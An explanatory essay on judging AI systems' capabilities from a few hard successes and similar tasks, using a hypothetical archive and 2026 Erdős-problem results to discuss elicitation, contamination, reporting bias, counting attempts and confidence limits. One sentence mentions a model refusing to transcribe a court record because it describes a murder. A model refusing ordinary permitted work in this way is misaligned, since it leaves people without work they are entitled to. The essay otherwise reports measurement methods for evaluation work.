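# Judging an AI system's capability from a few hard cases and from similar tasks

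## The two inferences and the claims they are meant to support

Assessing an AI system's capability means finding out what kinds of work it can do. Developers and regulators do this before a system is released, and organisations do it before they give the system work. Nobody can test a system on every task it might meet, so assessors have to infer how it would do on untested tasks from its results on the tasks that have been tried.

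People commonly make that step in one of two ways. The first is to conclude that the system can do a kind of work because it solved a few *hard cases*, tasks of that kind that skilled people find difficult. The second is to conclude that the system will do well on the *target tasks*, the whole set that the conclusion is about, because it did well on a *source task*, one it has already been tested on, and the target tasks look similar.

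A hypothetical archive has 10,000 handwritten court records and no money to pay people to transcribe them. It wants to know whether an AI model could do the job. In a demonstration, the model transcribed three very hard pages, with cramped handwriting and faded ink, without an error. It also has a high score on printed newspapers from the same period, which share spelling, place names and much of their vocabulary with the court records. The archivist thinks this is enough evidence, because a model that can read the hard pages should be able to read tidier ones, and a model that can read the newspapers should be able to read the court records. Both inferences are reasonable, but each is a guess that success on some pages predicts success on others, and the archive has checked neither.

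### What "can" means

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow a definition from the philosophy of human ability. They say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". They put "tried" in scare quotes and do not assume that a language model has intentions. A model counts as trying to add two numbers when addition is the best explanation of its output. To test this, they check that the output changes when something that matters to the sum changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but stays the same when the question is reworded. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but that is no evidence that it can add.

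The archive could run the same test. The transcription should change if someone alters a surname on the image of a page, but not if someone photographs the page again in different light. A model that outputs a likely surname for that village, regardless of what is written, is not transcribing, even when the surname is correct.

The definition also distinguishes capability from performance, and we observe only performance. A model may fail on a page it can read because the scan was too small, or because the record describes a murder and the model refuses to continue. So a failure does not prove that the model lacks the capability, and even a success is not quite proof that the model has it.

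Some researchers use "capability" more loosely. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses "accuracy" for the chance of a correct answer in a single attempt, and "capability" for whether a correct answer lies anywhere among the outputs a model might produce, with a probability threshold of about one in a hundred or lower. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ in one attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.02$ and $k = 100$, that probability is 87%, so the model is capable in the loose sense. With one attempt per page, though, it would get only about 200 of the archive's 10,000 records right, and the archivist would not know which 200. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) is stricter, counting a task as feasible only if the chance of success clears a set margin, to exclude "lucky guesses". The archivist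 needs the strict sense, which covers what the model would reliably succeed at with a proper set-up and a clear direction to try.

### Existence, reliability and breadth

"The model can transcribe our records" still leaves room for several claims:

- The model can transcribe a very hard page correctly at least once. This is an *existence claim*.
- The model transcribes 95% of the archive's records without error. This is a *reliability claim*, because it states a success rate, the share of the target tasks that the model completes correctly.
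- The model can do other kinds of work too, such as dating the records, summarising the cases, or reading the parish registers in the next room. This is a *breadth claim*.

The three perfect pages nearly settle the existence claim. One page would have been enough, provided the transcription came from the image and nobody corrected it afterwards. For some purposes, the existence claim is all anyone needs. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative and a higher rate would be a bonus. Relying on the existence claim works best where a correct result is easy to recognise. Harding and Sharadin add the example of harmful outputs such as hate speech, where it may be cause for concern if the model produces them in even one situation.

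An archive needs to know how often the model will be right, and the three pages are thin evidence for that. A model that gets half of such pages right will get three out of three about one time in eight. The chance is higher if the three were selected from a larger number of attempts, and a demonstration seldom makes clear whether they were. The pages were also picked because they were hard, so they are a poor sample of the 10,000, most of which are an ordinary clerk's routine work. To infer from the three pages how well the model will read the rest, the archivist has to assume that what is easier for a human reader is easier for the model.

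Two models with the same success rate can still differ in a way that matters to the archive. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that attempts ten tasks four times each. In one version, the model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. In another, it solves nine of the tasks at least once but none of them all four times. Both patterns could yield 24 successes in 40 attempts. The archive could use the first model if it found out which sorts of record to keep away from it. With the second, it would have to keep checking every page for as long as it used the model. The archive cannot distinguish the two by having three pages transcribed once each.

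The three pages provide almost no evidence about breadth, since reading difficult handwriting is only a small part of summarising a lawsuit. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes a similar caution about much larger bodies of evidence. The measures that show faster progress come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have focused their training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

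The newspaper score supports a reliability claim, possibly a very strong one, about printed newspapers. It is evidence about court records only if we also accept a breadth claim, that success on print extends to handwriting. Harding and Sharadin give a parallel example of a man who can spot forged vases from the Yuan dynasty. His record is evidence that he can spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike in the ways that matter. Newspapers and court records have similar vocabulary but differ in the shapes of their letters, which a transcriber has to decipher first.

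### Why both inferences come naturally

This kind of reasoning mostly works with people. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman gave groups of people several mental tests and found that those who did well on some usually did well on the rest. Psychologists have repeatedly found this pattern of correlations, which they call the positive manifold. Likewise, somebody who solves hard problems in a subject can usually solve the easy ones, so an archivist can reasonably hire a palaeographer who has deciphered three difficult pages.

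Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, asks whether the same must hold for AI systems or could turn out either way. He points out that the correlation depends on both the tests and the test-takers. A century of data on people therefore cannot establish it for a different population of test-takers. The correlation also varies among people. In one of Spearman's comparisons, it averaged 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability, though researchers still argue about why.

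People also make the inference from hard cases when they judge AI systems. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, and its results were unrelated to which problems people found hard. Participants in their experiment still expected such a relation, about half as strongly as they expected it of another person. They raised their estimate of the model more after seeing it solve a problem that was hard for people than after seeing it solve an easy one.

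The mistake led to worse decisions in a second experiment, in which participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while the humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. Yet 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. The figures for ChatGPT 3.5 are a poor guide to the abilities of a late-2026 model, but the finding about how participants reasoned does not go out of date with the model.

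Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tested the inference from similar tasks in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how it would do on another, collecting 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most pairs of questions drawn at random, people did not change their minds, so they generalise only between some questions. When they did generalise, they were consistent enough that a small language model could learn to predict their judgements. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a short exchange with a strong model left people overconfident.

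Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to explain how this can happen. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus will trust it with all of mathematics, and so will get more wrong answers from it than from the first model.

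*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* provides some evidence against the idea that people always interpret machine failures as they would human ones. In this Microsoft Research experiment, 577 participants watched an AI make errors in drawing diagrams. They used the AI less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This result doesn't apply to the archivist's case, because the experiment varied failures and the archivist is reasoning from successes.

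The inferences may still hold for AI. How hard people find a task might be a decent guide to a given model's results on a given kind of work, and researchers have built statistical models of difficulty to find out how good a guide it is. The answer may vary across models and kinds of work. *How Hard is Math?*, for example, reports a poor match between the difficulty that people assigned to problems from the Putnam competition for university students and several measures taken from language models' solutions.

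### Elicitation, contamination and jagged profiles

Suppose the archive tries the model on whole pages, each as a single image, and gets rubbish. The vendor then cuts each page into lines, supplies a list of local surnames, and gets a clean transcription from the same model. The difference is *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, budget and human help used to get a system's best performance. For this reason, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists details that a test report should specify, including the exact version of the system, how the testers accessed it, its settings and tools, how much computation it could use, and the prompts. Poor elicitation makes a system look weaker than it is, while lavish elicitation can lead a buyer to expect too much. If an engineer spent an afternoon on each of the three demonstration pages, the same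 work on 10,000 pages would take about twenty-seven years at one page a day.

*Contamination* means that test tasks or their answers were in the material the system learned from or could look up. Suppose the model's training data included a handwriting manual that printed one of the three pages beside its transcription. The perfect result may then show only that the model has a copy of the answer. Harding and Sharadin cite the finding that GPT-4, a model from 2023, had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning. Hard cases can be contaminated too, and a famous one may be more at risk than an obscure one.

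A *jagged profile* is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that does not follow what people find hard or easy. Unlike contamination, it involves no flaw in the test, because the model really does succeed at some tasks and fail at similar ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February, in the second *International AI Safety Report*, that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in an image. Particular gaps like this may close within months. For the archive, the worry would be a model that reads the worst handwriting correctly but copies marginal notes into the middle of a sentence on a legible page.

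### Why there are so few hard cases

It would help the archivist to get more than three pages, but hard tasks take a lot of effort at every stage. People have to find or write the tasks, run the system on them, and supply the right answers. For a page that hardly anyone can read, that last step means paying one of the few people who can.

The same shortage affects professional testers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a system is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude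 Opus 4.6, then a new model from Anthropic, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because there were far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human time for many of the long ones was a guess.

Easier tests are plentiful, but they stop being informative about the best systems once those systems all score near the top, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 standard tests for language models and found that nearly half were saturated, older tests more often than newer ones. Having experts put a test together helped it last longer, but this is expensive. Keeping the questions secret did not help. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks the field knows much better how to raise scores than how to make meaningful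 tests for the most advanced systems.

The title of METR's latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. It also tested models on work that requires judgement, including designing new AI evaluations. Models that could do this would ease the shortage of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored the results and considered none of them useful.

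## Finding out how many attempts lie behind the successes

How much the archivist can learn from three perfect pages depends on how many times the vendor ran the model to get them, which the pages themselves don't show. Suppose the model transcribes only 1% of very hard pages without error. If the vendor picked three pages beforehand and ran the model once on each, the model had a one-in-a-million chance of getting all three right. If the vendor ran it once on each of 300 very hard pages, the model had a 58% chance of getting at least three right, and the vendor could then bring three of those to the meeting.

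### What one success can tell apart

By the formula already used for repeated attempts, the chance that a 1% system succeeds at least once in 500 independent attempts is

$$1-(0.99)^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

For a 10% system, the probability is effectively 1. So a developer who makes 500 attempts will almost certainly have a success to report with either system. The report favours the 10% system by a factor of only $1/0.993$, or about 1.007. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely learns almost nothing from it, because their odds should move only from even to 1.007 to 1.

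Now suppose the developer makes a single attempt at a task that somebody else chose in advance. The 10% system succeeds with probability 0.10 and the 1% system with probability 0.01, so a success favours the 10% system by a factor of ten.

Making 500 attempts is fine, but reporting a success without the failures misleads readers. If the developer published all 500 results, readers could estimate the system's success rate far better than from the single success, since a system with a 10% success rate would succeed about 50 times and one with a 1% rate about five times. Confidence limits show how precisely such a count estimates the rate.

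### Reporting bias in research mathematics

Research mathematics provides the best evidence on this from 2026. Computers can check many of the proofs, so people seldom need to argue about whether a success is real, but the number of failed attempts behind it is often unknown.

News about AI tools' attempts at open problems is skewed towards success, which is called *reporting bias*. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained why in a social media post in January. A person or company whose tool makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to announce it, and if they do, fewer people pass the news on.

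In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems and called them "a selection". Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 but did not mention how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mastodon, passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. If the rumour was right and the failures cost as much as the successes, the cost per solution was nearer $100,000 than $2,000. The rumour was unconfirmed, but nobody outside the company had a better estimate.

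Tao returned to the subject that month in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He wrote that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability had not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, draw four criticisms from the essay:

- Developers announce successes and keep quiet about failures, which leaves outsiders with a numerator and no denominator.
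- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost.
- Outsiders can't tell how far human mathematicians steered the work.
- Part or all of a solution may already have been in print, and so in the model's training data.

Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, add a fifth criticism of their own. Nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems, so nobody could say which was best or when models first became able to prove such results.

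### A test on problems chosen beforehand

Their paper introduces a test designed to meet these criticisms. It uses problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left well over a thousand of them. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems, and in August 2026 it listed 652 as open.

Bloom had previously criticised people for treating the whole catalogue as a measure of AI progress. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and many of those AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. So for the new test he picked 68 conjectures that he judged difficult and interesting. He included a conjecture only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He acknowledges that another mathematician would have made a different list, but he made his before the models ran, which is what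 matters for measuring a success rate.

Each conjecture is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model must prove or disprove the conjecture, and a separate program checks whether the proof is valid. In the standard set-up, the model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access or human help, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

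Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems and published the results in September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. The published results therefore include all 338 failures in 340 attempts.

The 3% applies to that budget and set-up. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers calculated its spending from an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. With the extra money, Astra also disproved Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". That solution cost $405, which was over budget, so the testers left it out of the score. A slightly larger budget would have made the result three out of 68.

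The need to write everything in Lean probably lowers the score too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and run out of money before it finished the Lean version.

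### Other counts, and why they don't compare

Other people have published counts that include failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven keep a public database, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, of attempts by language models at open problems, most of them by GPT-5.2 Pro. Looking at it in January, Tao put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", with the successes overwhelmingly among the easier problems. Recalculating this rate requires care because "solved" in the database means only that the model produced what it presented as a solution. Reviewers then add labels such as "incorrect", "trivial", "known" and "accepted".

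Google DeepMind ran an agent on 353 open Erdős problems and reported in May that it had resolved nine (2.5%), at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The team used those 353 because other people had already written them in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom went through the nine and found that they were individual statements from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four.

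The largest count came in October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups, one for each problem, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts therefore cover about 9% of the problems. This was an improvement on August because the number of problems attempted was also reported.

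The numerator is less simple, because it depends on what counts as a success. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says the results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Counting only full solutions would make the rate about 6%. They also found that 42% of the 372 came with a complete Lean proof, and counting only those would make it about 4%.

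| Count (2026) | Problems tried | Who chose them | Effort | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanisvili and Seven's database, January | Open Erdős problems | Contributors | Varied, mostly GPT-5.2 Pro | A solution, on Tao's reading | 1–2% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 Erdős problems | DeepMind, from those already in Lean | A few hundred dollars each | A Lean proof of the statement | 2.5% |
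| FrontierMath Erdős, September | 68 Erdős conjectures | Bloom, for difficulty and interest | One attempt, $300 | A Lean proof or disproof | 3% for one system, 0% for four |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 open problems | OpenAI | Mostly one prompt to one agent | A solution or substantial progress | 9% |

There was a great deal of progress between January and October, but the figures in the last column can't measure it, because almost everything else changed along with the model. GPT-5.2 Pro got its 1 or 2% mainly from the easy end of the catalogue, which Bloom left out. Four newer models then scored 0% on his list, but that doesn't mean they were worse at mathematics. OpenAI's 9% may be higher than Astra's 3% because the model was stronger, because the problems were easier, or because partial progress counted and most results did not need a Lean proof. To separate these explanations, somebody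 would have to run the same model on both lists under the same rules.

A single list of problems can produce very different success rates. By 29 October, Epoch AI (2026) had recorded solutions to 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, or 25%. That figure includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, after any number of attempts and at any cost. It is useful for tracking how many of the problems are still open, but it doesn't measure how often a given system would solve one.

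### What else to recover

The number of problems a system solved doesn't show how many attempts it made. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI reported that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That rules out an elaborate team of agents for those results, but OpenAI could still have run the same prompt many times. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results came with their prompts and a summary of how the model approached the problem.

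Sometimes it is unclear what counts as one attempt. Quanta Magazine describes the method of Liam Price, an amateur who has contributed to several AI solutions to Erdős problems. He asks a chatbot for a solution, gives the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. Either the whole process or each round can count as one attempt, as long as failures are counted the same way.

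Computing cost needs the same care, because some results cost far more than the average. Leech and colleagues give the average for an October result as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000. But the most celebrated result in the release, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed), did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take OpenAI's remark to mean that it used far more computing. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on an earlier project involving the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. "The model can prove theorems like this" could describe any of these efforts, so a buyer with $300 to spend would want to know how much the proof in question cost.

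Counting failed attempts, the cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate this for Astra as $300 divided by 3%, or roughly $10,000 per solved conjecture, which they suggest may be modest for an important open problem. The archivist could do the same calculation for a page of court records, where $10,000 would be far too much.

Human help is harder to measure. Price and his friend Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to write prompts suggesting that the problem was easier than it was. A user who didn't know to do this would have got worse results from the same model. Price also says that he can't verify the solutions himself, so he and Barreto have had to find mathematicians who can. In another set of mathematical tests, Scientific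 American reports, the models produced large amounts of worthless text as well as correct answers, and separating the two took great effort. Similarly, if the archive's vendor employed a palaeographer to pick out the clean transcriptions from many bad ones, the demonstration partly measured the palaeographer's skill.

The choice of problem also matters, because a problem can stay open for fifty years without much serious effort to solve it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that in many cases nobody had seriously tried to solve them. If the people reporting a success chose the problem after seeing which ones the model could solve, its age is no guide to how hard it was. Fixing the list in advance, as Bloom did, removes this doubt.

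The last thing to check is whether the answer was already in print. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted what he believed was the first solution by an AI working alone to an open Erdős problem, number 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. A team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 conjectures marked as open and reported in January that it had solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more. Counting all 13 as discoveries would more than triple the success rate.

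Problem 281, which Erdős posed with Ronald Graham in 1980, is a more awkward case. Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve it in January, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao calling the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. A reader then found, by following references, that the result follows from a 1936 paper, which Erdős co-wrote, combined with a theorem by a mathematician named Rogers. Hardly anyone knew the theorem, because it had appeared in print only in a few pages of a 1966 textbook. Tao moved the problem to a different section of his public list of AI results, although he considered the model's proof "rather different" from the earlier one.

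It isn't clear how an assessor should count this. The model apparently did not copy a proof, so the success may still be evidence that it can find one. But the fact that the problem stayed open for 45 years is no longer evidence that it was hard, since the pieces of a solution had been available all along.

### At least one of k attempts, or all of them

A report that a system "solved the problem in four attempts" could mean that at least one attempt succeeded or that all four did. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, as before, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is $p^k$. For a system that succeeds half the time, these chances are 94% and 6% over four attempts.

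A success rate can also combine the attempts of several systems. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems in its second batch, at least one of four systems produced a solution that received a passing grade. That is the four systems' combined score, and each one alone may have passed fewer.

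Adamczewski and Bloom provide a rare look at both summaries on real work. After the main test, they ran Astra on the same conjectures again, with larger budgets and various set-ups. These attempts were not systematic, and they don't count towards the 3% score. Astra solved five conjectures at least once:

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
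| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

By the "at least one" standard, Astra solved five of the 68, or 7%. By the "all" standard it solved two, or 3%.

Astra also failed consistently, with no successes in 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures (two to five attempts at each). Including the 20 attempts in the table, it succeeded in 14 of 192. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, those 14 successes would have been spread over about a dozen conjectures, but they fell on five. Astra's overall success rate is therefore an average over a few conjectures that it solved every time or occasionally and many that it never solved.

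This makes it misleading to put an average rate into the formulas above. With $p$ at 7%, the chance of four successes in a row is about one in 40,000, yet Astra managed it on problem 126 and did better still on problem 74. The formula for "at least one" overestimates success, because it predicts that repeated attempts will keep producing new solutions across the whole list. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the main test, but raised the number of solved conjectures only from two to five. Finding out how success is distributed requires repeating the same tasks and publishing the result of each attempt.

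In mathematics, one success in a hundred attempts is often good enough, because Lean can pick out the valid proof. The archive has no such checker, so if the model transcribes a page five times and one version is perfect, somebody still has to read the page to find out which.

### When one success is enough

A single success is enough to show that a task can be done with an AI system, however many other attempts failed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even if Claude failed at a thousand other problems that week, or failed at this one a thousand times before succeeding, the hypothesis is still proved.

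The arithmetic partly supports the reply. One success in an unknown number of attempts can't distinguish a system that succeeds 1% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time, but it can distinguish either from a system with almost no chance. If a sceptic gives a system a one-in-a-million chance of solving a certain kind of problem, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts is 0.0005, compared with 0.993 for a 1% system. A success therefore favours the 1% estimate over the sceptic's by a factor of nearly 2,000, even if we hear nothing about the other 499 attempts. The Riemann hypothesis had resisted serious mathematicians for more than a century and a half, so "it tried a lot of problems and got lucky" is a weak explanation for solving it.

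A claim that an AI system can do something, based on one success, still has to describe what succeeded. Alpöge has said he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof therefore shows what Claude could do with a professional mathematician directing it, but not whether Claude would have found it alone.

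A low success rate can also be valuable when there are many problems to try, as Tao pointed out in the same January post in which he complained about reporting bias. With more than 600 Erdős problems open, a rate of one or two percent still produced an impressive number of new results, and the failed attempts used little besides computing time.

In security, one success may be all that matters. The people who rely on a flawed system have to repair it whether the model found the flaw on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth. They would still want to know the number of attempts, to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find the same flaw. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on finding cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview.

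## What a few results say about a success rate

Suppose the archivist sets the vendor's demonstration aside, draws three records at random from the 10,000 and runs the model once on each. All three transcriptions are perfect. There are no hidden attempts this time, and nobody picked the pages for being hard or easy. These conditions are nearly ideal for reasoning from a small sample, but the archivist can still infer very little about the success rate from three results.

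### When every result is a success

Let $p$ be the share of the 10,000 records that the model would transcribe perfectly. The chance that it gets $n$ randomly drawn records all right is $p^n$. For three records, a rate of 50% gives the one-in-eight chance mentioned earlier, which is too high to rule out, while a rate of 20% gives less than one in a hundred. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that survives is the one for which

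$$p_L^{\,n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p_L = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For three out of three, $p_L$ is 0.37. This is the exact lower limit at one-sided 95% confidence, where "exact" means calculated from the probabilities themselves, not from an approximation. (Software often reports a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and would put the lower limit at 0.29.) The three perfect pages are therefore compatible with a model that would get about 6,300 of the 10,000 records wrong.

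The 95% means that someone who always calculates the limit this way will set it above the true rate at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this model's true rate is above 37%, because that probability also depends on what the archivist believed beforehand.

Ten successes in ten attempts raise the limit to 0.74. The number of straight successes needed to support a given rate $R$ is the smallest whole number $n$ that satisfies $R^n \le 0.05$, or equivalently $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln R$. This gives 59 for a rate of 95% and 299 for 99%. Engineers use the same calculation to test components, and Quality Digest gives the same 59 for samples from a production line. METR (2026) reached nearly the same number as the 299 for AI systems, finding that measuring time horizons at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

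These totals assume no failures. If the model makes one mistake, the archivist needs 93 records to support 95%, and 473 to support 99%. A test that allows no failures also often fails good models. A model with a true rate of 97% meets the 95% standard but would get 59 records right in a row only 17% of the time, and even a 99% model would fail almost half the time.

The answer key has to be accurate too. METR warns that a test for 99% reliability needs an error rate far below 1% in its own tasks and labels. If the archive's palaeographer got one in a hundred reference transcriptions wrong, a flawless model would have only a 5% chance of matching all 299.

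### When every result is a failure

The same reasoning gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate, $p_U$, when the model fails on all $n$ records. The limit satisfies $(1-p_U)^n = 0.05$, so $p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warn against concluding from a few patients that a treatment is harmless.

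For larger samples, the upper limit is about $3/n$, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how people who monitor drug safety use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial has had.

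| Randomly drawn tasks | Lower limit if all succeed | Upper limit if none succeed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | no use |
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

This helps interpret the scores on Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures, where four systems solved none and GPT-6 Astra solved two. If the 68 were a random draw from a larger collection of similar problems, a system that solved none of them could still have a true rate of 4.3%, which is higher than the 3% Astra scored. Astra may well be better at mathematics than the other four, but these scores are not enough to show it.

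### What the archivist believed beforehand

A Bayesian calculation starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and updates it with the results. For counts of successes and failures, a beta distribution is the convenient choice. Its density at rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. A particular sequence of $s$ successes and $f$ failures has probability $p^s(1-p)^f$. The updated density is proportional to the product of the two, so it is another beta distribution, with $s$ added to $a$ and $f$ added to $b$.

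With $a = b = 1$, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After three successes the distribution is Beta(4, 1). Its mean is $4/5$, so the archivist should give the next random record an 80% chance of being right. The chance that the model's rate is 95% or better is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

Someone else could reasonably start with a different prior. A sceptic who has watched earlier models fail on old handwriting might choose Beta(1, 9), and an enthusiast might choose Beta(9, 1).

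| Prior | Mean before testing | Mean after 3 of 3 | 95% sure the rate is above, after 3 of 3 | Mean after 59 of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 31% | 12% | 87% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 80% | 47% | 98% |
| Enthusiast, Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 92% | 78% | 99% |

After the sceptic and the enthusiast have both seen three perfect pages, their estimates still differ by 61 percentage points, because each depends mostly on what they believed before. After 59 perfect pages, the gap is 12 points. With only three pages, the archivist therefore gets much more from a well-founded prior than from the pages, and could base that prior on how the model did for other archives with similar handwriting.

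Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, use the uniform prior throughout so that the test results alone determine the error bars. They accept that a prior based on real knowledge can give a narrower interval, but point out that such knowledge is often missing or unreliable and that a badly chosen prior adds bias. If two people disagree about the prior, it makes sense to run the calculation with both priors and see whether the decision changes.

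### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars on AI test scores come from a normal approximation. The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, so the 95% interval for a score $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

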